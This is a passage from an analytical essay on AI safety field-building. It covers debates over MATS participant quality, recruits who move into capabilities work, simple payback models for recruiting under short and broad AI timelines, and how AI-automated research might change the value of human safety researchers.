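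Kidd rejected the claim that half of participants couldn't explain the danger. He said MATS had often tried to run strategy workshops and reading groups, but participants were less interested in them than in its talks. One reader suspected that participants were too busy competing for money to extend their projects. Kidd doubted this, since three quarters of the latest group had won a six-month extension.

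An experimenter's motives, like those of the recruits Hendrycks wanted, matter less if researchers in the field already know what to work on. If they don't, an experimenter with no opinion about the danger will work on whatever a mentor or employer chooses, and will have less reason to turn down a better-paid job making AI more powerful.

One mentor used a third standard. He cared more about whether technical researchers wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works than about whether they worried about extinction. Most projects at the latest MATS poster session seemed shallow to him. Habryka replied that he wanted people at his own organisation to care about extinction, but felt much less strongly about this for the field as a whole.

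Mentors at MATS choose their own participants, so MATS's choice of mentors affects which standard it applies. According to *MATS mentor selection*, MATS chose additional mentors for winter 2024–25 by their average ratings from advisers and by whether they would broaden the range of research. About two thirds of the mentors who applied worked on interpretability, evaluations, or oversight and control, which all involve many experiments. The supply of mentors would therefore have led MATS to favour experimenters even if its staff had no preference.

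Mentors' ratings of MATS participants changed little from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, which supports neither Kidd's account of steady improvement nor Habryka's of steady decline. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts, and mentors gave 25% to 35% of participants in each cohort at least 8. Yet competition had increased, with completed applications rising from 878 for winter 2024–25 to 1,454 for summer 2025. The ratings begin in 2024, so Kidd may have had earlier improvements in mind.

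The ratings could also have stayed steady even if the quality of participants changed. The mentors were not the same people each time, and they may have judged participants against rising or falling expectations. They rated research skill, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission separately, but most of the variation in these ratings reflected a single overall impression. A high rating for knowledge of AI safety might therefore mean only that the mentor thought well of the person.

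The coding test offers at most weak support for Habryka's view of what MATS selected for. In the summer 2025 cohort, people with higher scores tended to get lower ratings for knowledge of AI safety and for commitment (both correlations were −0.33). But this can happen even if coding ability and understanding of AI safety are unrelated among applicants. Suppose mentors accept some people for their coding and others for their understanding of AI safety. Most applicants who are weak at both will be rejected, so those accepted will tend to be strong at one or the other. In the next cohort, the correlations were close to zero, at 0.05 and −0.14.

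### Two cohorts compared

One person who replied to Kidd had taken part in both the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts, in 2023 and 2025, and guessed that quality had gone down slightly. A few people in the earlier cohort had impressed them a great deal, and they saw less of that in the later one, but the earlier cohort also had more very incompetent people. Some members of the later cohort seemed never to have thought about extinction, though most were very concerned about it. When the participant polled them, a significant minority appeared to have pre-ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Habryka was therefore partly right, but his "half" was probably too high.

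This recollection could reconcile the two sides. Stricter screening for technical skill raises a programme's average by admitting fewer incompetent people, but it may also exclude some unusual people who would have been outstanding. If a few people do most of the useful work, a less strictly screened cohort could be worth more despite its lower average.

A commenter suggested that MATS had used up a backlog of people who had been interested in AI safety for years. The first cohorts could draw on this group, but later, larger cohorts had to come from people who had discovered the subject more recently. If so, average understanding would have fallen even without imitation or poor selection, and rejecting more applicants would not restore it. MATS could have avoided the fall only by staying small or waiting for newer people to learn more.

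A shrinking backlog should look different from imitation. If the backlog is running out, applicants should report shorter involvement in AI safety than before. If applicants are imitating the kind of applicant selectors want, they should claim as much involvement as before but do worse when someone tests their knowledge.

According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the summer 2026 application asked people how long they had been involved in AI safety and which courses they had taken. It also asked them to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ranking. Applicants could learn to produce that ranking without understanding it. MATS found the score useful as a low-effort screen but advised against trusting it blindly. It also found that applications with signs of AI-written text did worse, and recommended clearer rules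 on using AI.

The participant from both cohorts suggested a short test without internet access. It could include a question about why a system trained by reward might come to seek power. They also thought MATS should say openly that AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who only wanted the programme on their CV. In MATS's late 2025 survey of alumni, 30 people credited the programme with a stronger CV and 32 with greater skill. A place is clearly valuable as a credential, but the survey doesn't show how many people applied for that reason.

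### How fast newcomers can learn

Even a programme that selected its recruits perfectly could grow too fast for them to learn the field's existing knowledge. A commenter called this problem "Eternal September", early internet users' name for the period when newcomers began arriving all year round instead of mainly in September with the new students. Newcomers can absorb a field's knowledge, culture and strategic thinking before they teach the next intake if the field grows slowly enough, but if it grows too fast, they learn mostly from each other.

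The commenter didn't say how fast is too fast. Suppose newcomers need two years to absorb the field's knowledge, and nobody leaves. At 25% annual growth, the rate Kidd reported for researchers placed in safety work, 36% of the field would still be learning, with almost two experienced people for each learner. At 40%, the two groups would be about equal. At 78%, the rate needed for Kidd's hundredfold target, there would be more than two learners for every experienced person. But newcomers don't have to learn everything from existing members. Someone from machine learning may know more about current AI systems than a person who has spent ten years thinking about future ones.

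The same commenter objected to Kidd's plan of recruiting widely and filtering later. Filtering takes money and skilled people's time, and selectors with too many applications are more likely to overlook good candidates. People also need able peers in order to develop, so weak recruits in local groups could hold back others who might later have reached MATS.

The commenter also suspected that a few people produce most of the valuable research, and that a high concentration of talent attracts them more than a large field does. If so, a field that grew larger but less talented on average might achieve less, because it would attract fewer of these people. The commenter offered no evidence, and machine learning is a counterexample, since it kept attracting brilliant people while growing enormously.

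Kidd accepted that a larger intake can mean lower average quality. He said he would bet that participants in SPAR, the larger remote programme, had much less research impact on average than those in MATS. SPAR's size may still be justified, because its best participants can go on to more selective programmes. In an earlier comment, when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd said many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. If so, MATS could have admitted more people without lowering its standards much, provided it could find mentors for them.

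### Recruits who work on capabilities

A very able recruit can still do harm by moving to capabilities research. Adam Scholl saw this happen when someone he had recruited from MIRI's 2018 to 2020 workshops went to OpenAI. He thought those workshops and 80,000 Hours were probably the closest things to MATS at the time.

Scholl called this "paradoxical impact", by analogy with drugs that have the opposite of their intended effect. He suggested that quick recruiting might go wrong especially often because the people who are easiest to persuade in a few conversations may be more confused than average about what would help. There may also be more easy ways to worsen the danger from AI than to reduce it. He didn't conclude that people should have kept quiet about the danger, because he could hardly imagine humanity surviving a problem it didn't know about. But he expected that many early attempts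 to help would fail, and he wanted recruiters to take unusual care.

Kidd replied that he shared the fear but found MATS's record reassuring, because only about 2% of its alumni were working on capabilities at the leading companies. MATS had about 446 alumni by January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Kidd, so 2% would be about nine people.

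The published data roughly support this estimate, but they are limited. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a survey of people who finished the programme before winter 2023–24, found 49% working on alignment or control, 29% doing independent alignment research and 1.4% working on capabilities. The 1.4% is one person. Two more alumni who chose that answer replied too late to be counted, and including them would raise the figure to about 4%.

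One of the three described their job as "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and another was on its pretraining team. Pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires most of its general knowledge and abilities. The third worked at an incubator on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which doesn't sound like capabilities research. Without that person, the figure would be about 3%. But fewer than half of alumni answered the survey, and those who had left for capabilities teams may have been less willing to reply.

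In 2026, someone at MATS gave a ratio of 8 safety jobs to 1 capabilities job, which suggests a much larger number. If 80% of alumni work on safety, that ratio would put 10%, or about 45 people, in capabilities, though perhaps not all of them at the leading companies.

Kidd said that 27% of alumni were at the leading AI companies, and Scholl replied that in Kidd's position he would find this figure very alarming. Kidd then corrected himself, saying that 27% of the alumni working on safety did so at for-profit companies of any kind. He thought this work was good on balance, but acknowledged that some of their employers might later look harmful. When Scholl ran his workshops, people in AI safety had not yet turned against OpenAI. A list of alumni jobs that looks reassuring in 2025 could therefore look much worse five years later.

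### A study that could settle the matter

Kidd suggested following people from several training programmes over time to compare their results. To find out whether growth lowers quality, such a study would have to measure early and late cohorts in the same way. Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counted as quality. The study could have four parts:

1. Judges chosen by both sides would score projects from different years, without knowing who had done them, for technical skill and for relevance to preventing catastrophe.
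2. Every new cohort would take a supervised test on why AI might be dangerous, with fresh questions of the same difficulty each time.
3. Mentors who had taught several cohorts would rate each new group, and the study would compare those ratings only with the same mentors' earlier ones. Habryka had asked whether MATS had data of this kind.
4. Two years later, researchers would check where participants worked, and do the same for applicants who had narrowly missed a place.

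If technical scores rose while understanding fell, Kidd and Habryka would each have been right about the quality he cared about. If imitation were making selection less reliable, application scores would predict the other results less well each year. Comparing participants with applicants who just missed a place would help show whether MATS changed people's careers or mainly chose people who would have done well anyway.

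The study would need several years of data. Researchers comparing two cohorts of about 120 people each could easily miss a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation. At Kidd's rate of 2%, only two or three people in each cohort would go on to do capabilities work at the leading companies, so researchers would have to combine many cohorts or programmes to find a trend.

Admitting some applicants by lottery would give a more reliable comparison, but mentors volunteer their time and might leave if they couldn't choose whom to teach. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place requires no change to admissions, and MATS already has their application scores.

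## Do short timelines reduce the value of recruiting people?

In AI safety, "timelines" are estimates of how long it will be until AI transforms the world, and short timelines usually mean a few years. Some people in the field think short timelines make recruiting a poor use of time. They argue that a new researcher takes years to become useful, so an experienced researcher who expects transformative AI soon should do research instead of training successors. Tracking recruits for several years also makes sense only if the field has that long.

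Others argue that short timelines make recruiting more valuable. One person can't do ten years of research in three, but four people might. If the deadline is close, the field has to do many things at once and needs more people to do them. This argument depends on how much of the work people can share, while the argument that short timelines make recruiting less valuable depends on how quickly recruits become useful.

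### Had the deadline for recruiting passed by 2022?

Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, imagined someone starting a local AI safety group. The founder spends two years developing good programmes and another two expanding them, and the group then runs for five years. Members take five years to become capable researchers and do five years of effective research, which makes a total of 19 years. Leong concluded that the critical period for research might be coming soon but the one for movement building might already have arrived, so anyone who might be good at recruiting should start quickly.

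The 19 years end when the last members finish their research. Someone who joined in the first year could be a capable researcher by the sixth, so the group would still have achieved something if AI arrived after 12 years.

Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks's collaborator on pragmatic AI safety, thought that if timelines were short, the critical period was already over. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) was five years away, he expected recruiting undergraduates "to not matter at all". If it was ten years away, the time for recruiting them was almost over. He said outreach to executives, policymakers and established machine learning researchers had a different deadline. Aaron Scher agreed, and thought outreach to graduate students and more senior people could still be worthwhile in the last five years before AGI. If a sudden advance caused panic, good arguments prepared beforehand could also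 help direct that panic towards something useful.

Abby Hoskin asked why someone worried about short timelines wouldn't move people from community building into alignment research. Leong would have supported this more if more confident that timelines were short, but put the chance at only 25% to 70%. Leong also thought humanity might be most likely to survive if AI came later, in which case planning only for early AI would be a mistake.

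Another reader, Justis, questioned the five years of training, because many of the best safety researchers seemed to have done strong work almost immediately or after about a year. If so, Leong's timetable was much too slow for the most able recruits, and Woodside's deadline for students was too early.

### Research that people can share

In a 2023 comment on *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, MATS argued for recruiting faster. It said it had been trying to "parallelize" AI safety since summer 2022, as much as was prudent given the mentors and talent available. In its view, more careful serial research would be better only if the deadline were distant, so its work had become more important as timelines shortened.

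Serial research, which Ord described in 2014, has steps that must be done in order. In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI gave an example in which making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers could divide 900 of those years into separate five-year projects, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each need 25 years of continuous work. A field of 184 people could finish everything in 25 years, but a field of 10,000 would need just as long.

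Soares invented these figures to argue against research that brings AI closer in exchange for some progress on safety. Recruiting could fail under the same figures. If AI arrived in ten years, a large enough field could complete nine tenths of the research and still not know how to make AI safe.

He thought people could share the work of observing how current systems behave, but that theoretical work had to be done mostly in sequence. His examples were Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which he thought had required someone to withdraw for years to rebuild the basic concepts. A follow-up discussion, *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, asked readers to suggest ways of dividing it anyway.

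One reader objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can share work much more easily, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. Another replied that alignment wasn't yet a well-defined engineering problem, though many engineers could help once somebody had worked out the framework. Even if Soares is right, there is some reason to recruit engineers early, because the field might not have time to train them after the framework is worked out.

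Soares later gave a second reason to doubt that more researchers would help. He argued that four times as many highly skilled alignment researchers would not finish in a quarter of the time, because each new person with the vision to lead research tends to start a new direction. If every direction takes 30 years, adding more of them does not produce an answer sooner. He thought assistants and good support could perhaps double one leader's speed.

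Several readers thought this was too pessimistic, because some directions might take much less time than others. Suppose each has a 5% chance of succeeding within ten years, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 40% with ten directions and 79% with 30. Recruiting more leaders would help a great deal, even if none of them worked together. But one reader pointed out that it would not help if every direction needed more time than was left.

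MATS mostly trained people to run and refine experiments, which is close to the kind of work Soares thought people could divide among themselves, so the two positions are compatible in principle. If time is short, people who think experiments will solve most of the problem should want many more MATS participants. Those who think the unsolved part is theoretical should look for a few people who can lead new lines of research, though they may think it is already too late to find them.

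### A simple model of the payback

Suppose an experienced researcher gives up a year of research to recruit one person. The recruit trains for two years and then does half as much useful work each year as the recruiter would. With *T* years left when training begins, and *T* at least 2, the recruit's total contribution is:

Years of work gained = 0.5 × (*T* − 2)

The unit is a year of the recruiter's own work. The recruiter gave up one such year, so recruiting breaks even when *T* is four, which is five years from the start of the year spent recruiting.

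Nobody knows how much time is left, so the table gives three possibilities and an invented probability for each.

| Years left when training begins | Probability | Years of work gained | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 40% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 30% | 11.5 | 3.45 |
| Average | | | 5.2 |

On average, the recruiter gains 5.2 years of work for the one year given up. Two thirds of this gain comes from the 25-year case, which has only a 30% chance. Because the recruiter can lose at most one year, and the gain grows the later AI comes, someone can take the three-year case very seriously and still recruit.

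The average counts a year of work as equally valuable in all three cases. Direct research would look better if work mattered more when AI was close, but with these probabilities, a year of work would have to be worth 29 times as much in the three-year case as in the other two for direct research to beat recruiting.

Other assumptions make a larger difference. The next table changes one or two at a time and keeps the same probabilities.

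| Assumption | 3 years left | 10 years left | 25 years left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 4 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Recruit trains for six months and is as good as the recruiter | 2.5 | 9.5 | 24.5 | 11.9 |
| Recruit trains for five years | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Recruit does at most five years of useful work | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Recruit would have joined a year later anyway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

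If the recruit would have joined a year later anyway, recruiting is a net loss at every horizon, because the recruiter gives up a full year of work to gain half a year. For programmes that mostly reach people already on their way into AI safety, this matters more than any forecast about AI. Limiting the recruit's useful work to five years, whether because people change careers or because AI takes over their work, removes most of the advantage of long horizons, but recruiting is still a net gain.

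The model also allows only one recruit a year, and a good programme may recruit more. If BlueDot's seven staff had all worked there since 2021, 80,000 Hours' estimate of about 100 careers would work out to nearly three careers per person per year. In the three-year case, three recruits would do 1.5 years of work, enough to justify the year spent finding them.

### How long recruits take to become useful

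A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked whether short timelines were a reason to prefer direct work. Someone replied that timelines were a consideration for programmes aimed at much younger people, such as high school students. But the respondent thought most capacity-building would look very good even on very short timelines, because people, including some university students, often did useful work less than a year after becoming involved.

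The career stories in Bergal's post include some quick starts, but how quick they were depends on when you start counting. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, took a master's degree in machine learning and started a doctorate, partly to prepare for safety work. He began safety research in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. He became useful almost immediately after joining MATS, but he began safety research about seven years after he was given the book.

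Ryan Kidd's path was shorter. He returned to the idea of near-term AGI around 2020, during a physics doctorate, and was helping to lead MATS by late 2022. Both men had years of scientific training when they joined MATS, so recruiters did not have to provide it.

Bergal chose to describe these careers, and all of them were successful, so they can't show how long a typical recruit takes. They do suggest that some audiences need to be reached earlier than others. A programme that finds experienced engineers can produce results within three years, while a talk to first-year students usually can't. One of the disputants had doubts even about adults, guessing that perhaps half of the people who began serious work on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability. This person expected AI to match top experts by 2028 and would already have given less priority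 to the earliest stages of recruitment.

### Planning for a range of dates

Benjamin Todd wrote in April 2025 that many effective altruists should reconsider their plans because timelines had shortened significantly between 2022 and 2024. For example, he said general movement building for effective altruism had become less attractive relative to direct work on AI. Many people recruited through a general movement go on to work on other causes, and those who reach AI safety take longer to get there. His remark therefore applies less to a course that teaches machine learning engineers about AI risk.

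Todd also thought many people should prepare to have more influence in the 2030s, even though this might be too late. Investing in skills, organisations or a movement could increase someone's influence about tenfold. Even with a 50% chance that AI would arrive first and make the investment worthless, it would still increase their expected influence about fivefold.

He was replying to Holly Elmore of PauseAI, who thought people in AI safety spent too much time discussing timelines. She had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster but worse ones. They seemed to think work counted only if they finished it before the median forecast, the date by which AI has a 50% chance of having arrived. Elmore pointed out that a project can do good before it is finished, and that AI may come after the median date. Some people who came to PauseAI for career advice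 had ruled out a doctorate for the same reason, though a doctoral student can organise other students long before graduating.

In 2026 Toby Ord argued in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, for planning around a range of dates for the arrival of transformative AI. He defined transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if their aims were wrong, and that were doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date was 2038, and he was 80% confident that it would arrive in between three and 100 years. He thought the range should be wide because well-informed people disagreed so much and many of them were very uncertain themselves.

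Ord listed kinds of work that can do a lot of good, but only after some years, including training promising students and building a movement. Over three years, most of this work would achieve less than something quicker. Over longer periods, it could grow far beyond what one person could do. For example, in 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members.

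Ord also used the example of writing a book, which he thought took about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan, write and publish it. Given his one in five chance that AI would arrive first, a book kept about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If someone's best option took five to ten years to have an effect, he guessed that it would still be their best option about half the time once they had allowed for the chance of AI arriving sooner. But he thought direct work was more valuable while few people were doing it, and that this could matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

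Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters with short timelines, also gave a wide range of dates. His median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Forethought published the probabilities he gave for each American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later.

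To apply the payback model to these figures, suppose training started when Ord's essay appeared and AI arrived halfway through whichever term it came in, or after 25 years in the last case. The recruit would contribute nothing if AI came in the first term, 1.5 years of work if it came in the second, 3.5 in the third and 11.5 in the last case. The average is about 3.7 years of work for the one year given up. Three quarters of that average comes from the last case, and the rest adds up to just under one year.

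Under this model, Kokotajlo's forecast therefore supports recruiting only for someone who values work in the late cases. Someone who thinks that AI will do all the useful research by then, or that the field will have plenty of people without today's recruits, should be nearly indifferent about recruiting.

Ord thought the wider world was doing too little to prepare for AI arriving early, but that people in AI safety might be doing too little to prepare for it arriving late. In July 2026 he recommended that people specialise. Those who could achieve something immediately should continue, while those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up just because AI might come first. A field can therefore have many recruiters and many direct workers even if everyone in it agrees about when AI will arrive.

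### When extra effort matters most

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, uses "leverage" to mean how much a person could achieve if AI arrived at a given date. This is separate from how likely that date is. The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

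Forethought judged that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage if advanced AI arrives in two to ten years, with direct work favouring the shorter end of that range and funding the longer end. If AI arrives early, there is more risk to reduce and fewer people are working on it. But avoiding a takeover would be worth about 30% to 50% more if AI arrived in 2035 than in 2027, partly because a slower transition makes extreme concentration of power less likely. Reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thought experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately might well achieve that larger reduction.

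Recruiting is more like funding, because it needs time to take effect. Effective altruism has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a community grows to 1.2 to 1.6 times its original size in two years and 2.6 to 9.3 times in ten. Forethought expected outreach to high school and college students to be much less valuable if AI research was going to be automated by 2027.

According to the same note, a shortage of talent would probably be a bigger problem than a shortage of money on short timelines, because there would be little time to train researchers or start projects. This complicates the argument that a close deadline calls for more people. Trained researchers would be more valuable, but partly because beginners would not have time to become researchers. The field could respond by persuading experienced people to change jobs, which is a different kind of recruiting from running a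 student group.

If advanced AI arrived late, governments, donors and other institutions would have more time to take up the problem, so each recruit would probably make less difference. Suppose a year of work is worth a third as much in the ten-year case as in the three-year case, and a tenth as much in the 25-year case. With the original probabilities, a year spent recruiting would still be worth a little over twice as much as a year of direct work, down from more than five times as much when all work counted equally.

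Oscar Delaney, who agreed with Ord about broad timelines, listed considerations on both sides in 2026. He included Cotton-Barratt's point that each person's work matters more if AI comes early, and added that it would then be easier to predict what kind of AI people would face. People who thought catastrophe unlikely might focus on early arrival because they believed most of the danger came from it. Those who thought catastrophe very likely could focus on later arrival, when humanity would have a better chance.

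Delaney also noted that people can switch from a short-term plan to a long-term one more easily than the reverse, because they will have time to reconsider if AI turns out to be further away than expected. But he made an exception for plans such as community building, which need a sequence of steps and cannot be rushed at the end.

A response to the list drew the simpler conclusion that people should do the work for short timelines now and the work for long ones later, if there is still time. We can use the payback model to roughly estimate when this makes sense for recruiting. Suppose someone does a year of research now and puts off a year of recruiting for four years. If AI is three years away, this gains half a year of work. If it is ten or 25 years away, this loses two years of work because the recruit starts four years later. With the original probabilities, waiting is worthwhile only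 if work in the three-year case is more than nine times as valuable as in the others.

That threshold is much lower than 29 because the person who waits can still recruit if AI comes late. Some people in AI safety may believe that early AI is nine times as important, especially if they expect hardly anyone else to be ready for it. The threshold would be higher if recruits recruited others, because the delay would then mean losing more than one person's work.

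Delaney also thought that people with the same forecast should focus on different timelines depending on their position. Staff at AI companies and in important government posts should concentrate more on very short timelines, and high school students more on long ones.

### Training and recruiting in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the worry about long training had spread beyond AI safety. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reported renewed interest in a June talk by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic. He thought AGI might arrive within three years, and that a single prompt to a new model might soon surpass two years of a researcher's work. He no longer considered the usual path from a doctorate to a permanent university post a safe choice. But he recommended going into AI safety, interpretability and policy, so his warning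 was about slow routes into research rather than new people joining.

In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) gave doctoral students at MIT a more encouraging answer. Isola argued that a student's job is to look for the frontier of knowledge, and that the student can follow it if it moves. Isola also argued that forecasts might be wrong by a factor of ten. Isola expected that becoming an expert would take people about as many hours as before, since the human brain was the limit, and thought human expertise would matter for a long time.

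Isola was writing about AI research in general, but the disagreement affects safety recruits directly. In the payback model, someone who trains for five years does nothing useful if AI arrives in three. Doctoral students publish research while they train, so the model underestimates their contribution, though a student who spends the first two years on coursework would still contribute little before AI arrives.

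Recruitment for AI safety continued. In September, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed field-building among its recommended AI careers. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) reports advice collected that autumn, mostly at a conference in Oxford, which amounted to "Do things. Ideally with other people." Working with others would help a newcomer correct mistaken views quickly. The advice is sensible on any timeline, but it matters more if a recruit has only a year or two to catch up.

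Many newcomers could not get started even then. In early December, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* described several months of mostly unsuccessful applications for research jobs in AI safety. A recruit who waits a year for a place loses half a year of work in any of the model's three cases. That is a small part of the recruit's contribution with 25 years left, but all of it with three years left. Programmes that expect AI soon therefore have a particular reason to shorten their application rounds and find places for people who are already qualified.

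Slowing AI down would also make recruits more valuable. In the payback model's three-year case, one extra year doubles a recruit's contribution from half a year of work to a full year, so a programme with 100 such recruits would gain 50 years of research. People who campaign for a slowdown can also start sooner than researchers, since tasks such as writing to politicians don't require two years of training. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, debated which of the two deserved more money and effort, and their positions moved much closer together.

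## Does automated research make human recruits worth less or more?

In the payback model, only people do research. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of it, at least inside the companies that build them. This could change what a recruit is worth well before AI transforms the world.

AI can be a substitute for researchers, doing the same job for less money, in which case the field should recruit fewer people and spend more on computing. It can also be a complement that makes each researcher, including new recruits, more productive, as a better microscope does for a biologist. The same system can be first a complement and then a substitute, because a tool that takes over tasks one at a time helps the researcher until no tasks are left.

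### From half the tasks to all of them

Take a research project that occupies one person for 100 days. If AI does half the tasks in negligible time, the person finishes in 50 days and produces twice as much in a year. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the project takes ten days and the person produces ten times as much. If AI does everything, the project takes no human time, and an extra person adds almost nothing. When AI does a share *s* of the work, and *s* is less than 1:

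Output per person = 1 / (1 − *s*)

On this arithmetic, a recruit's value peaks shortly before it falls to zero. The same limit came up in a discussion of METR researcher Thomas Kwa's analysis of how much AI helps Anthropic's staff. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace the other half, even instant programming can only double output.

The arithmetic leaves out two large costs. Someone has to check the AI's work, and experiments need computing power, which doesn't grow just because researchers have more ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt for the second cost:

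Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Doubling the labour raises progress by only 46% if computing power stays the same. The table adds both effects to the illustration, on the assumption that checking a task takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do it.

| Share of tasks AI does | Output per person, ignoring both costs | With checking | With checking and fixed computing power |
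|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 100% | No limit, so an extra person adds almost nothing | 5 | 2.4 |

People remain useful even when AI does every task, because checking each project still takes 20 days of human time. But checking also makes the earlier gains much smaller, and with both factors included, a recruit in a field where AI does 90% of the tasks produces twice as much as before, rather than ten times. These results depend on the guess that checking work takes a fifth as long as doing it. A person needs almost no time to check a proof by computer, but checking an argument about how a future AI might behave could take as long as writing it.

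A recruit's value also depends on how much work the rest of the field does. In Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model, doubling the total amount of work halves the value of each additional unit. If AI makes everyone in the field twice as productive, a recruit does twice as much work, but each unit is worth half as much, so the recruit's value stays the same. If AI adds workers instead, recruits lose value. With three AI researchers for every human, each as good as a human, the total would be four times as large and a recruit would be worth a quarter as much.

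### What AI could do by late 2026

The most detailed outside examination of an AI company's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

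*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

Tadepalli accepts that progress has sped up but attributes less than half of the speedup to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, which accounts for some of the speedup. If this is right, a safety organisation that gives its researchers AI agents but no extra computing power for experiments should expect a smaller gain than Anthropic's.

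METR was measuring the speed at which models become more capable. Anthropic's safety research could have stood still all year without changing the estimate.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That is close to the three AI researchers per person in the example above, but an agent's day is worth less than a person's. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. In the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours.

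In November OpenAI published a second report on research acceleration, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help.

| Task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
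| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to October) |

Researchers choose which tasks to hand over and lose time on attempts that fail, so the 46% figure doesn't show that each researcher produces 1.85 times as much, as the formula would imply. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, so the figures don't isolate improvement in the agents.

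The researchers' own opinion of the agents may be a better guide. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In Greenblatt's formula, the answer about computing power implies a figure of about 1.3.

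All these averages cover OpenAI's whole research organisation, so the figures for safety research alone could be very different from those for the rest. A researcher who had just joined the company hoped safety organisations would publish similar data, to show whether AI was speeding up safety or capabilities more.

### Choosing what to work on

When AI agents can only follow instructions, people still have to decide what to do. Researchers call the ability to make such decisions well "research taste". *TastyBench*, a post about measuring research taste in language models, separates strategic taste (picking the right problem) from tactical taste (designing good experiments and interpreting the results). If AI overtakes people in tactical taste, researchers will lose the work of designing experiments as well as running them, and will mainly choose problems.

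*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models for something close to strategic taste in safety research. It asked them to pick the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Experienced safety researchers had already judged the pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. An individual researcher would agree with the resulting preferences about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. Random guessing would average 50%, but with so few pairs it could come close to 60% by luck.

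The benchmark treats experienced researchers' preferences as correct, so even a score of 100% would not impress someone who thinks most of the field is working on the wrong problems.

### Carlsmith on research that is hard to judge

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this difficulty in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, beginning with the reasons for automating it. Making extremely capable AI safe could take an enormous amount of difficult work, and there might be very little time. People are slow, and few of them can do this research. If AI takes over capabilities research while safety still depends on human labour, he thought human safety researchers would probably run out of time unless companies held back.

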